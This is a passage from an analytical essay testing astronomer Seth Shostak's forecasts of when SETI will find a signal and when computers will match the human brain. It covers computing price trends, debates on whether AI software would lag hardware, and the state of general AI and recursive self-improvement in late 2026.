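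The desktop threshold is sensible for forecasting when robots will be common, but Shostak is interested in when a society builds its first thinking machine, which could be very expensive. A budget of $20 million is 20,000 times as large as $1,000, a difference of 14.3 doublings. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing at every scale, and that amount doubles every 18 months, the supercomputer reaches parity about 21 years before the desktop. Using the desktop's date therefore makes Shostak's interval longer than it needs to be.

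### When would a desktop match all of humanity?

Shostak claims that a desktop would match the whole human species 20 years after desktops match a single human brain, but the same formula gives about 49 years. There were nearly seven billion people in 2009, so computing power would have to grow by a factor of nearly seven billion. That takes about 33 doublings at 18 months each.

For a desktop computer to go from matching one human brain to matching all of humanity in 20 years, its computing power would have to double about every 7 months. If it doubled every 18 months, it would double only about 13 times in 20 years and match some 10,000 people. Even at Moravec's fastest rate, one doubling a year, it would match about a million.

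Kurzweil made the same comparison but allowed more time. In his 2001 essay, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in about 2023 and that of 10 billion brains in about 2049. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave 2020 for one brain and 2055 for all human brains. The table shows how fast computing power would have to double, on average, for each forecast to come true.

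| Forecast | Years from one brain to all of humanity | Average doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil in Scientific American | 35 | about 13 months |
| Kurzweil in 2001 | 26 | about 9 months |
| Shostak at Caltech | 20 | about 7 months |
| Shostak in *ET machines sought by astronomer* | 5 | under 2 months |

Kurzweil's figure of 26 years already includes accelerating growth. In his model, the power of computers is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build them, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount of computing people do. Better computers therefore help to produce better ones, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then adds exponential growth in total spending on computers, which makes the growth rate rise. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines has a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and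 8 months in 2049. So even Kurzweil, who expected faster growth than almost anyone, didn't predict a 7-month doubling time before 2049.

Shostak may have misjudged how many doublings it takes to reach seven billion. Such an error would barely weaken his argument about aliens, because 49 years is still short compared with a few centuries, and a machine doesn't need to match the whole species to outthink its makers.

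Moore's law is too slow to produce the jump Shostak predicted in 2010, from a machine with one person's intellect to a successor that exceeds all of humanity's five years later. At 18 months per doubling, computing power grows tenfold in five years, so the successor would match about ten people. Matching all of humanity would take a doubling about every 55 days.

The claim therefore rests on machines that improve themselves. Moravec reported that by the late 1990s manufacturers needed a little under nine months to bring a new generation of computers to market. At that rate, if the improvement had to come from new chips, each generation would have to be about thirty times as powerful as the last. Better software could spread much faster, since a machine can copy a new program without building a factory. The five-year figure is thus mainly a guess about how much a thinking machine's software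 could improve, which a graph of computing power per dollar does not measure.

Intelligence may also not add up the way processing power does. Seven billion people don't solve a problem seven billion times as well as one person, so a machine might outthink them all with much less than their combined processing power. That would make the five-year estimate more plausible, but nobody could calculate it from a doubling time.

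The clock speed of Shostak's home computers doubled only every three years. Clock speed understates the trend he needs because it leaves out how much work the processor does in each step and how much the computer costs. Kurzweil therefore preferred speed per dollar, which also reflects design improvements such as working on several instructions at once.

If computing power per dollar had doubled only every three years after 1998, Moravec's 17.6 doublings would take 53 years and parity would come in about 2051, still only about 150 years after radio. A desktop would then need another 98 years to match the whole human species.

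## How have Shostak's dates moved, and does it matter?

Shostak's dates for hardware parity have moved back and forth more than they have moved steadily later. At Caltech in 2009, he gave 2020 as the date for a desktop computer. A year later, *ET machines sought by astronomer* quoted him as expecting "consumer-grade computers" to reach parity by 2040. He also gave 2020 in his undated interview with Abbasi. In his symposium essay for the SETI Institute, from 2016 or later, he put parity less than a decade away. *Electronic E.T.* (Wall, 2016) paraphrased him as saying in a talk that September that relatively cheap devices had already overtaken the brain.

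If computing power doubles every 18 months, the date when computers match the brain varies by about 20 years across Carlsmith's range of brain estimates. That is as long as the gap between 2020 and 2040, so Shostak could have got both dates from the same trend, though he didn't explain the change. The 2016 paraphrase is harder to defend, because even in 2020, at the price Carlsmith reported, $1,000 did not buy enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain.

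The dates for thinking machines are spread over a much longer period. BBC News' *Alien hunters 'should look for artificial intelligence'* reports Shostak saying in 2010 that people would probably build them "in this century". Quoted in *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*, an undated Gizmodo post, he puts computers within fifty years of radio and AI another fifty to a hundred years after that. Counting from 1945, the date he usually gives for computers, AI would arrive between 1995 and 2045. He allowed "a century or two" after radio and lasers in his introduction to the symposium papers, and "a few centuries" in his own essay in the same collection.

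More recently Shostak has said less about dates. In June 2021 he wrote in The Guardian that AI researchers expected machines to beat humans on an IQ test by mid-century (reported in Tangermann, *Astronomer: Aliens Will Most Likely Resemble AI if We Ever Make Contact*). Spalding (2025), in *AI Aliens*, quotes him telling Popular Mechanics that machines will design better machines, without giving a date. In March 2026 he said on a podcast that he was sure a machine would be the most capable intelligence on Earth in 100 years (Cosmic Log, *AI could make alien contact easier for 'Project Hail Mary'*, 2026).

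| When he said it | What he dated | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | A desktop matches the brain's processing power | 2020, "or 2050 or 2100" | Shostak |
| 2010 | Consumer computers match it | 2040 | *ET machines sought by astronomer* |
| Undated | Most home computers match it | 2020 | Abbasi |
| 2016 or later | Everyday computers match it | In less than ten years | SETI Institute |
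| September 2016 | Cheap devices exceed it (reporter's paraphrase) | Already happened | Wall |
| 2010 | Thinking machines | Probably this century | BBC News |
| 2010 | A society's change to artificial intelligence | At most a few hundred years after it can signal | *ET machines sought by astronomer* |
| Undated | AI | 50 to 100 years after computers | Gizmodo |
| Undated | A machine as smart as people | Perhaps 10, 50, 100 or 200 years after hardware parity | Abbasi |
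| 2016 or later | Machines that equal people | Mid-century if AI researchers are right; this century or the next | SETI Institute |
| September 2016 | Machine successors | 2100, 2150 or 2250 | Wall |
| June 2021 | A machine that beats people on an IQ test | Mid-century, according to AI researchers | Tangermann |
| March 2026 | A machine is the most capable intelligence on Earth | 100 years from now | Cosmic Log |

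Shostak attributes the mid-century dates to AI researchers, so if 2050 passes without a thinking machine, they will have been wrong but his own argument will be unaffected. His own dates are mostly looser. His March 2026 remark, for example, is about which intelligence will be ahead a century from now, so it is consistent with a thinking machine arriving next year or in 2120.

### "It doesn't matter"

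When Shostak offers a late date, he usually adds that it makes no difference. He said this in 2009 about hardware parity and in 2016 about the thinking machines themselves, giving 2100, 2150 and 2250 as possible dates. He has a good reason, since the societies that SETI might detect could be millions of years old.

Moving the arrival of thinking machines from 2100 to 2250 lengthens the biological phase after radio from 200 years to 350. If the machines then transmit for a million years, biology's share of the society's transmitting time rises from 0.02% to 0.035%, which would make no practical difference to a search. So if the machines last, a delay of 150 years doesn't change Shostak's conclusion about aliens.

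The delay does change what supports the conclusion. If parity comes in 2040, the later of Shostak's two dates, and the machines come in 2250, his latest date for them, then the computing trend covers the first 140 years after radio and the remaining 210 depend on software. The claim therefore gets little support from Moore's law and depends mainly on Shostak's belief that people will work out how to build a mind within a couple of centuries of having a big enough computer.

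A claim this loose is also hard to test. If nobody has built a thinking machine by 2100, the mid-century forecast will have failed. But if the claim is only that the machine arrives at some point in the 350 years after radio, with every year equally likely, there was a 43% chance of seeing no machine in the first 200 years. On a rival theory in which the job takes many thousands of years, the chance was close to 100%. Someone who began 90% sure of Shostak's claim over this rival should still be about 79% sure of it in 2100.

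If the machine were late, the reason would be more informative than the delay itself. A proof that brains do something essential that no computer can do would refute the claim. A plateau in AI research lasting generations, despite ample hardware and effort, would weaken it a good deal.

Contact could also provide a counterexample to the idea that others follow our path, if astronomers heard from a society that had used radio for 100,000 years and was still run by animals. Shostak told the reporter whom Gizmodo quotes that he had bet dozens of astronomers a coffee that any signal would come from artificial life. Even a signal might not settle the bet, because astronomers can learn very little about a sender from a narrowband tone.

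### A forecast with deadlines

Shostak has also used the same computing trend to predict when SETI will find a signal. Shostak (2003), in *Alien life is not so far away*, a speech to an astronautics congress in Bremen, predicted that radio telescopes would pick up an alien transmitter between 2014 and 2027. The calculation requires estimates of how many societies are transmitting, which determines how many stars astronomers must examine to find one, and of how quickly astronomers are examining them.

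A simplified version shows how it works. The Galaxy has about 200 billion stars. If N societies are transmitting, there is on average one for every 200 billion/N stars. Let S be the number of stars that astronomers have examined so far, and suppose that S doubles every 18 months. Then

years until the first signal = 1.5 × log2(200 billion / (N × S)).

In 2009, Shostak said that astronomers had carefully examined fewer than 1,000 stars over a wide range of frequencies. The next table uses 1,000 as the value of S for that year and the three estimates of N that he quoted, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the writer Isaac Asimov and Frank Drake.

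| Estimate of N | Stars per transmitting society | Shostak's date | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, about 2 million | 100,000 | 2015 | 2019 |
| Asimov, 670,000 | 300,000 | 2023 | 2021 |
| Drake, 10,000 | 20 million | 2027 | 2030 |

The dates agree to within four years, and Shostak allowed for the shape of the Galaxy, which the formula ignores. Sagan's N is 200 times Drake's, but it brings the first signal forward by only about 12 years. As with the estimates of the brain, exponential growth turns a very large disagreement into a small difference in dates.

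Shostak expected astronomers to have examined the nearest million star systems by 2027, and thought that would be enough even if Drake was right that the galaxy has 10,000 societies. This assumption is more generous than it seems. Dividing 200 billion stars by 10,000 societies gives 20 million stars for each, so a million is enough only if astronomers can tell in advance which one star in twenty is worth examining. In his undated column *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?*, Shostak acknowledged that with 10,000 societies "we might need to search millions of star systems". He later told The Debrief, in *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens by 2036*, that his gut told him a million was the right number.

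### The coffee bet

In Bremen, Shostak bet everyone in the audience a cup of Starbucks coffee that SETI would succeed within two dozen years. Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us well before We Find Out about Them*, from January 2018, gives 2027 as the year he would have to pay. He made the same bet at Caltech in 2009, which moved the deadline to 2033, and again in a talk, *ET is (probably) out there* (Shostak, 2012).

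He has kept offering it since, in his Nautilus article *If ET Exists, We'll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016), at a New York event covered by BGR (2017), and in an interview with Garkoti, *SETI scientist Seth Shostak is confident 'we will find evidence for extraterrestrial life before 2035'* (2026). He also stood by the 2012 version in RNZ's *Scientists sense they are getting closer to discovering aliens* (2021).

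| Date of the bet | Deadline | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 2027 | 24 | Scientific American |
| Spring 2009 | 2033 | 24 | Shostak |
| April 2012 | 2036 | 24 | Shostak |
| November 2016 | 2035 | 19 | Nautilus |
| October 2017 | 2037 | 20 | BGR |
| June 2021 | 2036 | 15 | RNZ |
| November 2026 | Before 2035 | About 8 | Garkoti |

Between 2003 and 2012, Shostak's deadline moved nine years later, so success was always 24 years off. Since then it has stayed between 2035 and 2037, and his bet has become riskier each year. He joked at Caltech that when SETI astronomers predict a discovery, the date tends to match their retirement. He was about 60 when he made the Bremen bet, so a 24-year wait doesn't fit that pattern very well.

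Shostak has also changed what he is betting on. The Bremen forecast was about an alien transmitter, whereas the 2012 bet and the latest one are about extraterrestrial life. In his interview with Abbasi, he described three ways to find life, which he considered about equally likely to succeed first: drilling on Mars or visiting another world in the solar system, studying distant planets with a space telescope, and SETI. Finding a microbe on Mars would therefore win him the later bets but would not fulfill the Bremen forecast.

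In March 2026, Alan Boyle of Cosmic Log reminded Shostak of his forecast that SETI would find aliens by about 2025, and Shostak conceded and promised him a coffee. "Maybe it was just wishful thinking," he said, though he thought he had based the forecast more on the known rate of improvement in the searches. He conceded early, since the Bremen bet runs until October 2027. Eight months after conceding, he was offering the bet again.

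Astronomers still have no confirmed signal from another civilization. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* (October 2026) reported no sign of life of any kind beyond Earth. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*, reviews the candidate signals that astronomers have not fully explained. The best known is the Wow! signal, a narrowband burst that an Ohio telescope recorded for 72 seconds in 1977. Later searches never found it again, and a recent proposal is that it came from a cold cloud of hydrogen lit up by radiation from a star.

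### Did the search reach the speed he assumed?

The 2003 and 2009 forecasts relied on the Allen Telescope Array. In 2009 it had 42 dishes, and Shostak expected it to grow to 350, "funding permitting". A 2010 BBC News caption still gave its future size as 350 dishes. The array had 42 in November 2016 and has 42 today.

An array with 350 dishes would have 8.3 times the collecting area. A signal weakens with the square of distance, so the larger array could detect the same transmitter about 2.9 times as far away. If stars are spread evenly, there are 24 times as many within that range.

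Extra computers could not make up for the missing dishes. Better electronics let a telescope check more frequencies and more stars at once, and this part of the search can follow Moore's law. Collecting area grows far more slowly. Shostak told science journalists in 2017 that the total area of the world's radio telescopes grows roughly 100-fold per century, according to Scientific American. That is one doubling every 15 years, a tenth of the rate at which he says SETI speeds up. The next big step is the Square Kilometre Array, a pair of telescope arrays under construction in South Africa and Australia. According to the magazine Astronomy (2026), it should come online in the early 2030s with about 10% of the square kilometre of collecting area it is named for.

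Computing fell behind as well. In 2016 the Allen array was examining three stars at a time, and Shostak wrote in Nautilus that more computing power could raise this to over 100. He also wrote that a million star systems would be hundreds of times as many as astronomers had carefully examined, so they had examined a few thousand at most. If the number had doubled every 18 months from 1,000 in 2009, it would have passed 30,000 by then.

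His date for reaching the millionth star system is the clearest measure of the delay, because it depends only on people and their equipment. In 2009 he expected to reach it by 2027, and in 2016 he expected it to take up to two more decades. By the time he gave The Debrief a date of 2036, he was also saying that SETI's speed doubled "roughly every two years". Going from 1,000 stars in 2009 to a million in 2036 requires the count to double about every 2.7 years.

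Faster software may make up for some of the delay. In November 2025, Breakthrough Listen reported that an AI system built with the chip maker Nvidia could process telescope data more than 600 times as fast as its existing software, according to Cosmic Log. That is over nine doublings, or almost 14 years of progress at Shostak's original rate. But the system was used to search for fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio energy, and faster software does not increase the size of a telescope's dish.

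Because the search has been slower than planned, the lack of a signal is little evidence of how many societies exist. Even if Sagan was right and one star in 100,000 has a transmitting society, a search of 5,000 stars had only about a 5% chance of including one, so the lack of a signal by the end of 2015 hardly tested his estimate. Shostak had told Abbasi that if nobody found life within 20 years, "either we didn't spend the money or we're lonelier than we thought", and so far the lack of money is enough to explain the result.

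He has been less consistent about what a longer silence would mean. At Caltech he said that if SETI found nothing within a generation, something was "very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". In *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?* he gave the search until the middle of the century, when he thought astronomers could have checked every star in the Galaxy (the formula above gives 2050). If they still found nothing, he would change the search strategy, and he thought he was unlikely ever to conclude that nobody was there. In 2016 he wrote that SETI can prove that aliens exist but never that they don't.

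He did say he would worry if the space telescopes of the time failed to find Earth-sized planets, but astronomers now estimate that 10% to 20% of star systems have one in the habitable zone. He also said he would worry if a later telescope, the Terrestrial Planet Finder, detected no life on any such planet. Funding for that telescope ran out, so that test has not taken place.

### Shuch and Myers on the forecast

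H. Paul Shuch, a SETI researcher who shared Shostak's hope of success, objected to the forecast in *When Will We Achieve Contact?*, a 2004 editorial for the SETI League. He accepted that astronomers can predict how many channels and stars they will have searched by a given year, but argued that they cannot predict contact because the other end of the link "is completely out of our hands". He suspected that Shostak had named a date because the Allen array needed donors, who like to know when they will see a return.

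Shuch also quoted the caveats from Shostak's journal paper. Shostak had assumed that every transmitter in the Galaxy was detectable and that his telescopes covered the right frequencies. He had ignored how powerful the transmitters were and how much of the time they were on. These omissions are serious, though the formula can account for some of them. If each transmitter points our way only 1% of the time, astronomers need about 100 times as many observations, which adds another ten years at 18 months per doubling. If most transmitters are too weak for any telescope we have, or don't use radio at all, astronomers won't find them by making more observations of the same kind. Shuch suspected that radio might be rare even if technology was common.

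In *The SETI boondoggle*, the biologist P. Z. Myers (2013) went further and called Shostak's whole argument ridiculous. He was more impressed by the vast distances between stars than by their vast number. He argued that ordinary broadcasts fade too much to reach us, so aliens would have to aim a signal at the Earth and use a significant fraction of their star's energy to send it. Humans don't do this, and he saw no reason to expect that aliens would.

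Myers was wrong about the energy. At Caltech, Shostak compared a Sun-like star 100 light-years away with a laser beside it. In a billionth of a second, less than one photon from the star lands on a square metre of the Earth. The most powerful lasers people have built could deliver hundreds or thousands in that time, if focused by a mirror about a metre across. But such a beam would cover only the inner solar system, so the sender would still have to choose to aim at us. Shostak suggested that aliens might notice the oxygen in our atmosphere, which has been visible for two billion years, and add the Earth to a long list of planets to signal. He called this "pure speculation", and Myers's question about motive is still a good one.

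Myers's main complaint was about biology. Shostak takes life's early appearance on Earth as a sign that life is common. Myers agreed, but pointed out that bacteria are far from being able to build radios. Life has existed here for about four billion years and radio for about one hundred, or one part in 40 million. That fraction reflects how recently radio arrived, and would grow if our technology lasted, but it doesn't measure how often life produces technology. Both men had only Earth as evidence for that.

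If Myers is right, N could be very small and Shostak could lose his bet repeatedly. That would not refute the timing argument, which is about what happens to a society after it has radio, however few such societies there are.

### Who is supposed to be transmitting?

Shostak made both forecasts in the same Caltech talk, but they fit together awkwardly. To predict a signal by 2027, he assumed that thousands of societies were broadcasting from the kinds of star system astronomers prefer to examine. A few minutes later he said that searching systems with Earth-like planets might be "the wrong strategy". In his congress abstract that autumn, he warned that such searches might be looking for short-lived targets.

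Suppose only biological societies broadcast from these systems. If one new society appears each year, as the 1961 meeting guessed, and each stays biological for 300 years after radio, 300 exist at any time instead of Drake's 10,000. In the formula, the smaller number delays the first signal by less than eight years, from 2030 to 2038.

That assumes the telescopes could detect their signals. Shostak estimated in 2003 that with 10,000 societies in the Galaxy, the nearest would be about 1,000 light-years away. With 300, it would be nearly 6,000 light-years away, and its signal would be about 33 times weaker. If collecting area doubles every 15 years, it would take about 76 years to make up the difference.

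The forecast works better if machines do the broadcasting, since they could keep N high by transmitting for thousands of years. But they would also have to stay near the stars on the target list and continue sending signals that outsiders can detect. In his symposium essay, Shostak argued that machines would prefer places with abundant energy, such as the surroundings of black holes, and that nobody can know whether they would broadcast. He also thought that the first machine in a region might permanently outcompete every later one. The Galaxy might then have one dominant machine intelligence instead of the 10,000 or more separate societies that the forecast assumes.

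## Is faster hardware enough to produce a thinking machine?

At Caltech in 2009, Shostak said that a desktop with the processing power of a brain might be able to think "if the software guys can keep up". He offered little evidence that they would. AI had disappointed people for decades, and he repeated the researchers' usual defence that a lack of success is not a lack of progress. Testing his forecast therefore means checking both whether computing kept getting cheaper and whether software kept up.

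### Did the computing trend continue?

Shostak's example of growth was the rising clock speed of his own computers, but clock speeds had levelled off in about 2005, four years before he spoke.

Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of heat. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of its circuits (how much charge they store at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For about thirty years, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. They stopped when lowering the voltage further made transistors leak too much current. If clock speeds had kept doubling every three years, a computer in 2026 would run at more than 50 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6.

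Transistors kept shrinking, but more slowly. Intel said in 2015 that its new generations were arriving about two and a half years apart instead of two. Chip makers increasingly gained speed by designing chips to do more calculations at once. A graphics processor, or GPU, first designed to draw video game images, has thousands of simple units working in parallel. This suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another's results.

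Price-performance therefore held up much better than clock speed. In an older study, the research group Epoch AI found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs overall and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. In Steven Ponce's chart of Epoch's data, the best GPU of 2008 delivers about 500 million FLOP/s per dollar and the best of 2022 delivers more than 50 billion. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

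Epoch AI estimates a faster trend for AI chips, with performance per dollar growing by about 49% a year since 2023 and so doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In mid-2024, an observer could reasonably have thought the trend was ending, much like the engineers of the 1970s whose warnings Moravec collected.

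### How much of a brain does $1,000 buy?

At the price Carlsmith reported for 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations per second. For a comparable figure today, the starting point is Epoch's measure of chip performance, the bit-operation. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets less credit for working with short, imprecise numbers. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives a rough figure for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, and another year of growth at 49% brings it up to late 2026:

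$1,000 × (1.4 × 10^12 / 16) × 1.49 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second.

The next table compares both years with the estimates of the brain, and extends the trend at one doubling every 1.7 years.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Share that $1,000 bought in 2020 | Share in late 2026 | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 100% | 1,300% | 2020 |
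| 10^14, Moravec | 10% | 130% | 2026 |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough for Carlsmith | 1% | 13% | 2031 |
| 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil | 0.05% | 0.7% | 2039 |
| 10^17, high end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2043 |

Shostak took his 2020 date from Moravec's graph, and it was about six years too early by Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power. His later date of 2040 fits Kurzweil's estimate almost exactly. His assumed growth rate, usually a doubling every 18 months, was also close. Growing from Moravec's starting point of 500 million instructions per second in 1998 to 1.3 × 10^14 in 2026 takes 18 doublings, or one every 19 months.

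This comparison somewhat overstates the computing power that $1,000 buys. Epoch uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, and its prices leave out the rest of the computer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that similar figures also leave out electricity and cooling. A buyer can't spend just $1,000 on such a chip either, since Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. However, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in today's money, so adjusting for inflation doubles the computing power the money buys today.

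A laboratory with a large budget reached parity much earlier than any desktop. At Carlsmith's 2020 price, $20 million bought 2 × 10^17 operations per second, which is above the top of his plausible range. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million and was used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, became the first computer to perform 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. If he is right, people had the hardware for a thinking machine a year before Shostak's talk and lacked only the software.

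### The case that software would lag

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the SETI Institute and Berkeley the money to start the Allen Telescope Array. He and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, also wrote one of the best-known attacks on the forecasts that Shostak relies on. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) argues against Kurzweil's prediction that a singularity would arrive by 2045.

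According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves start from the fact that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration of science, but that science tends to slow down. They called this the "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a complex natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Chip makers have an easier job, because they are improving a device that people designed and already understand.

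Duplicating a brain runs into the same difficulty, because a map of its parts would not show how they work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that even a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate how it flies. As for building a mind from scratch, an AI program in 2011 could play chess or diagnose a disease, but it failed on questions even slightly outside its subject, and nobody knew how to combine such programs into a general intelligence.

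The strong version of Shostak's argument predicts the date of a thinking machine from a graph of computing power. It has a serious problem, because making a computer a thousand times faster does not fix a wrong program. The Roadrunner supercomputer shows that the hardware can be available well before the right program is.

The complexity brake is a much less effective objection to the weak version of Shostak's argument. Allen and Greaves expected that people at the end of this century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near. But 2100 is only 200 years after radio, and Shostak allows until 2220. The brake would have to hold for several centuries to refute him, and Allen and Greaves didn't argue that it would.

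### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's later book. He then argued that software improves quickly too.

His best evidence was a standard problem in production planning. A computer would have needed 82 years to solve it in 1988 but only one minute by 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed 43,000. Over those 15 years, the hardware doubled in speed every 18 months and the algorithms every 12.

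So software can improve even faster than hardware, though Allen and Greaves assumed the opposite. However, production planning is a mathematical problem with a known goal, and a programmer can tell at once whether a new method is better, which nobody could say of general intelligence in 2011.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he assigned about half of that to the brain. That is far too little to specify every connection, so the genome must describe repeated patterns and a way of learning, and experience must supply the remaining detail. This is a good reason to think that a fairly short program could learn to be intelligent. But Shostak's argument depends on how long people would need to find such a program, and the genome's size gives little indication of that.

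### How machines became general

AI companies build their systems from scratch, starting with a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They give it a task, such as predicting the next word in a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. This process repeats over trillions of words. Further training then rewards the network for solving problems and following instructions.

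Nobody had to understand the brain to do this. Neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how people think, and AI researchers can explain only part of what happens inside the networks they train. Allen and Greaves were right that understanding would lag behind hardware, but wrong that a general machine would require that understanding. Kurzweil predicted software progress more accurately, although he expected much of it to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

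The companies used computation to make up for their lack of understanding. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 in 30 years. A billion dollars' worth of the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 could do that in about three hours at peak speed, and companies train their largest models for weeks or months. They can therefore use hundreds of times as much computing as a person does while growing up. Shostak's threshold, a desktop that matches the brain, is a poor guide to when this approach becomes possible, because it accounts for the computing needed to run a mind but not to produce one.

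AI companies have much more effective computing power than they did a few years ago, partly because chips are cheaper. The companies also spend more, and their algorithms get more out of each operation. We can roughly estimate how much each of the three contributed from 2023 to 2025.

Epoch's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending grew about 2.2 times a year. The performance that a dollar bought grew about 1.5 times a year over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips explain a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.3 to 6.7 for everything else. Most of that is probably better algorithms, but some of it is price competition between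 companies.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.5 | 13–17% |
| More spending on chips | 2.2 | 26–33% |
| Better algorithms (and lower profit margins) | 3.3–6.7 | 50–61% |

The split is approximate, since companies use many of these chips to serve customers, and the price of running a model may not fall at the same rate as the price of training one. But even a large correction would not change the order of the contributions. Algorithms account for about half or more of recent growth, compared with about a sixth for the trend on Moravec's graph.

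Spending can't keep growing at this rate. If it grew 2.2-fold each year until 2030, chip purchases would reach about $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Kurzweil's model at least included growth in spending, whereas Shostak's graph holds the budget at $1,000.

Over a longer period, hardware accounts for more of the progress. The 18 doublings since 1998 make computing about 260,000 times cheaper, so a training run that costs $100 million today would have cost $26 trillion then, nearly a year's output for the whole world. No company could have afforded it, even with today's algorithms.

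Cheap computing also helps people find better algorithms by letting them test more ideas. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs tend to improve at the same rate as the machines available to researchers. Shostak left out this link between hardware and software. Roadrunner is consistent with Moravec's claim, since few AI researchers could use a machine like that in 2008, and the methods that now work advanced quickly once ordinary laboratories could run them on GPUs costing a few hundred dollars each.

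### How general is AI in December 2026?

Shostak judges whether a machine thinks by its general ability, which Deep Blue lacked. Engineers no longer face the choice Peter Voss described, between a machine that excels at one task and one that is mediocre at many. As of December 2026, a single leading model can write software, prove new theorems, translate between dozens of languages and answer hard questions about medicine or law, often at a professional level.

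Shostak said at Caltech that AI researchers had stopped discussing whether machines would write the Great American Novel, compose symphonies or teach high-school chemistry, and were asking whether we could turn the machines off. Today's AI mostly passes if those three tasks are treated as a test of general ability. Models can teach high-school chemistry, and AI programs write novels and compose music, though few critics would call any of the novels great.

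AI is weaker at long projects where nobody has defined the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

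The writer Ramez Naam thinks popular forecasts exaggerate how much AI can do alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the longest task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

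This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI does in an ordinary working day. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found the scores themselves harder to interpret. The title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure". But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Even if the length of task that AI can handle doubled just once a year, AI would reach the forecast level about five years late, and Shostak's argument would still hold with a delay of a century.

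Whether a thinking machine already exists depends on how much independence the term requires. If general ability is enough, as Shostak's remarks about Deep Blue and Voss suggest, people built one about 125 years after radio. If the machine must also run long projects without supervision, no one has built one yet. The interval would be 128 years if OpenAI met its target. Both intervals are well within "a few centuries" and within the two centuries or less that he once gave for humanity.

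### Have machines begun to redesign themselves?

In Shostak's argument, machines go from matching one person's intellect to exceeding all of humanity's in five years. This depends on machines designing better machines, which AI companies call recursive self-improvement.

In its October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

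Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed the next month. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, in an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal writes that AI systems now help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. But Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs on its own, and he stressed that humans would continue to oversee it.

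Both statements can be true. Suppose AI takes over a fraction a of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

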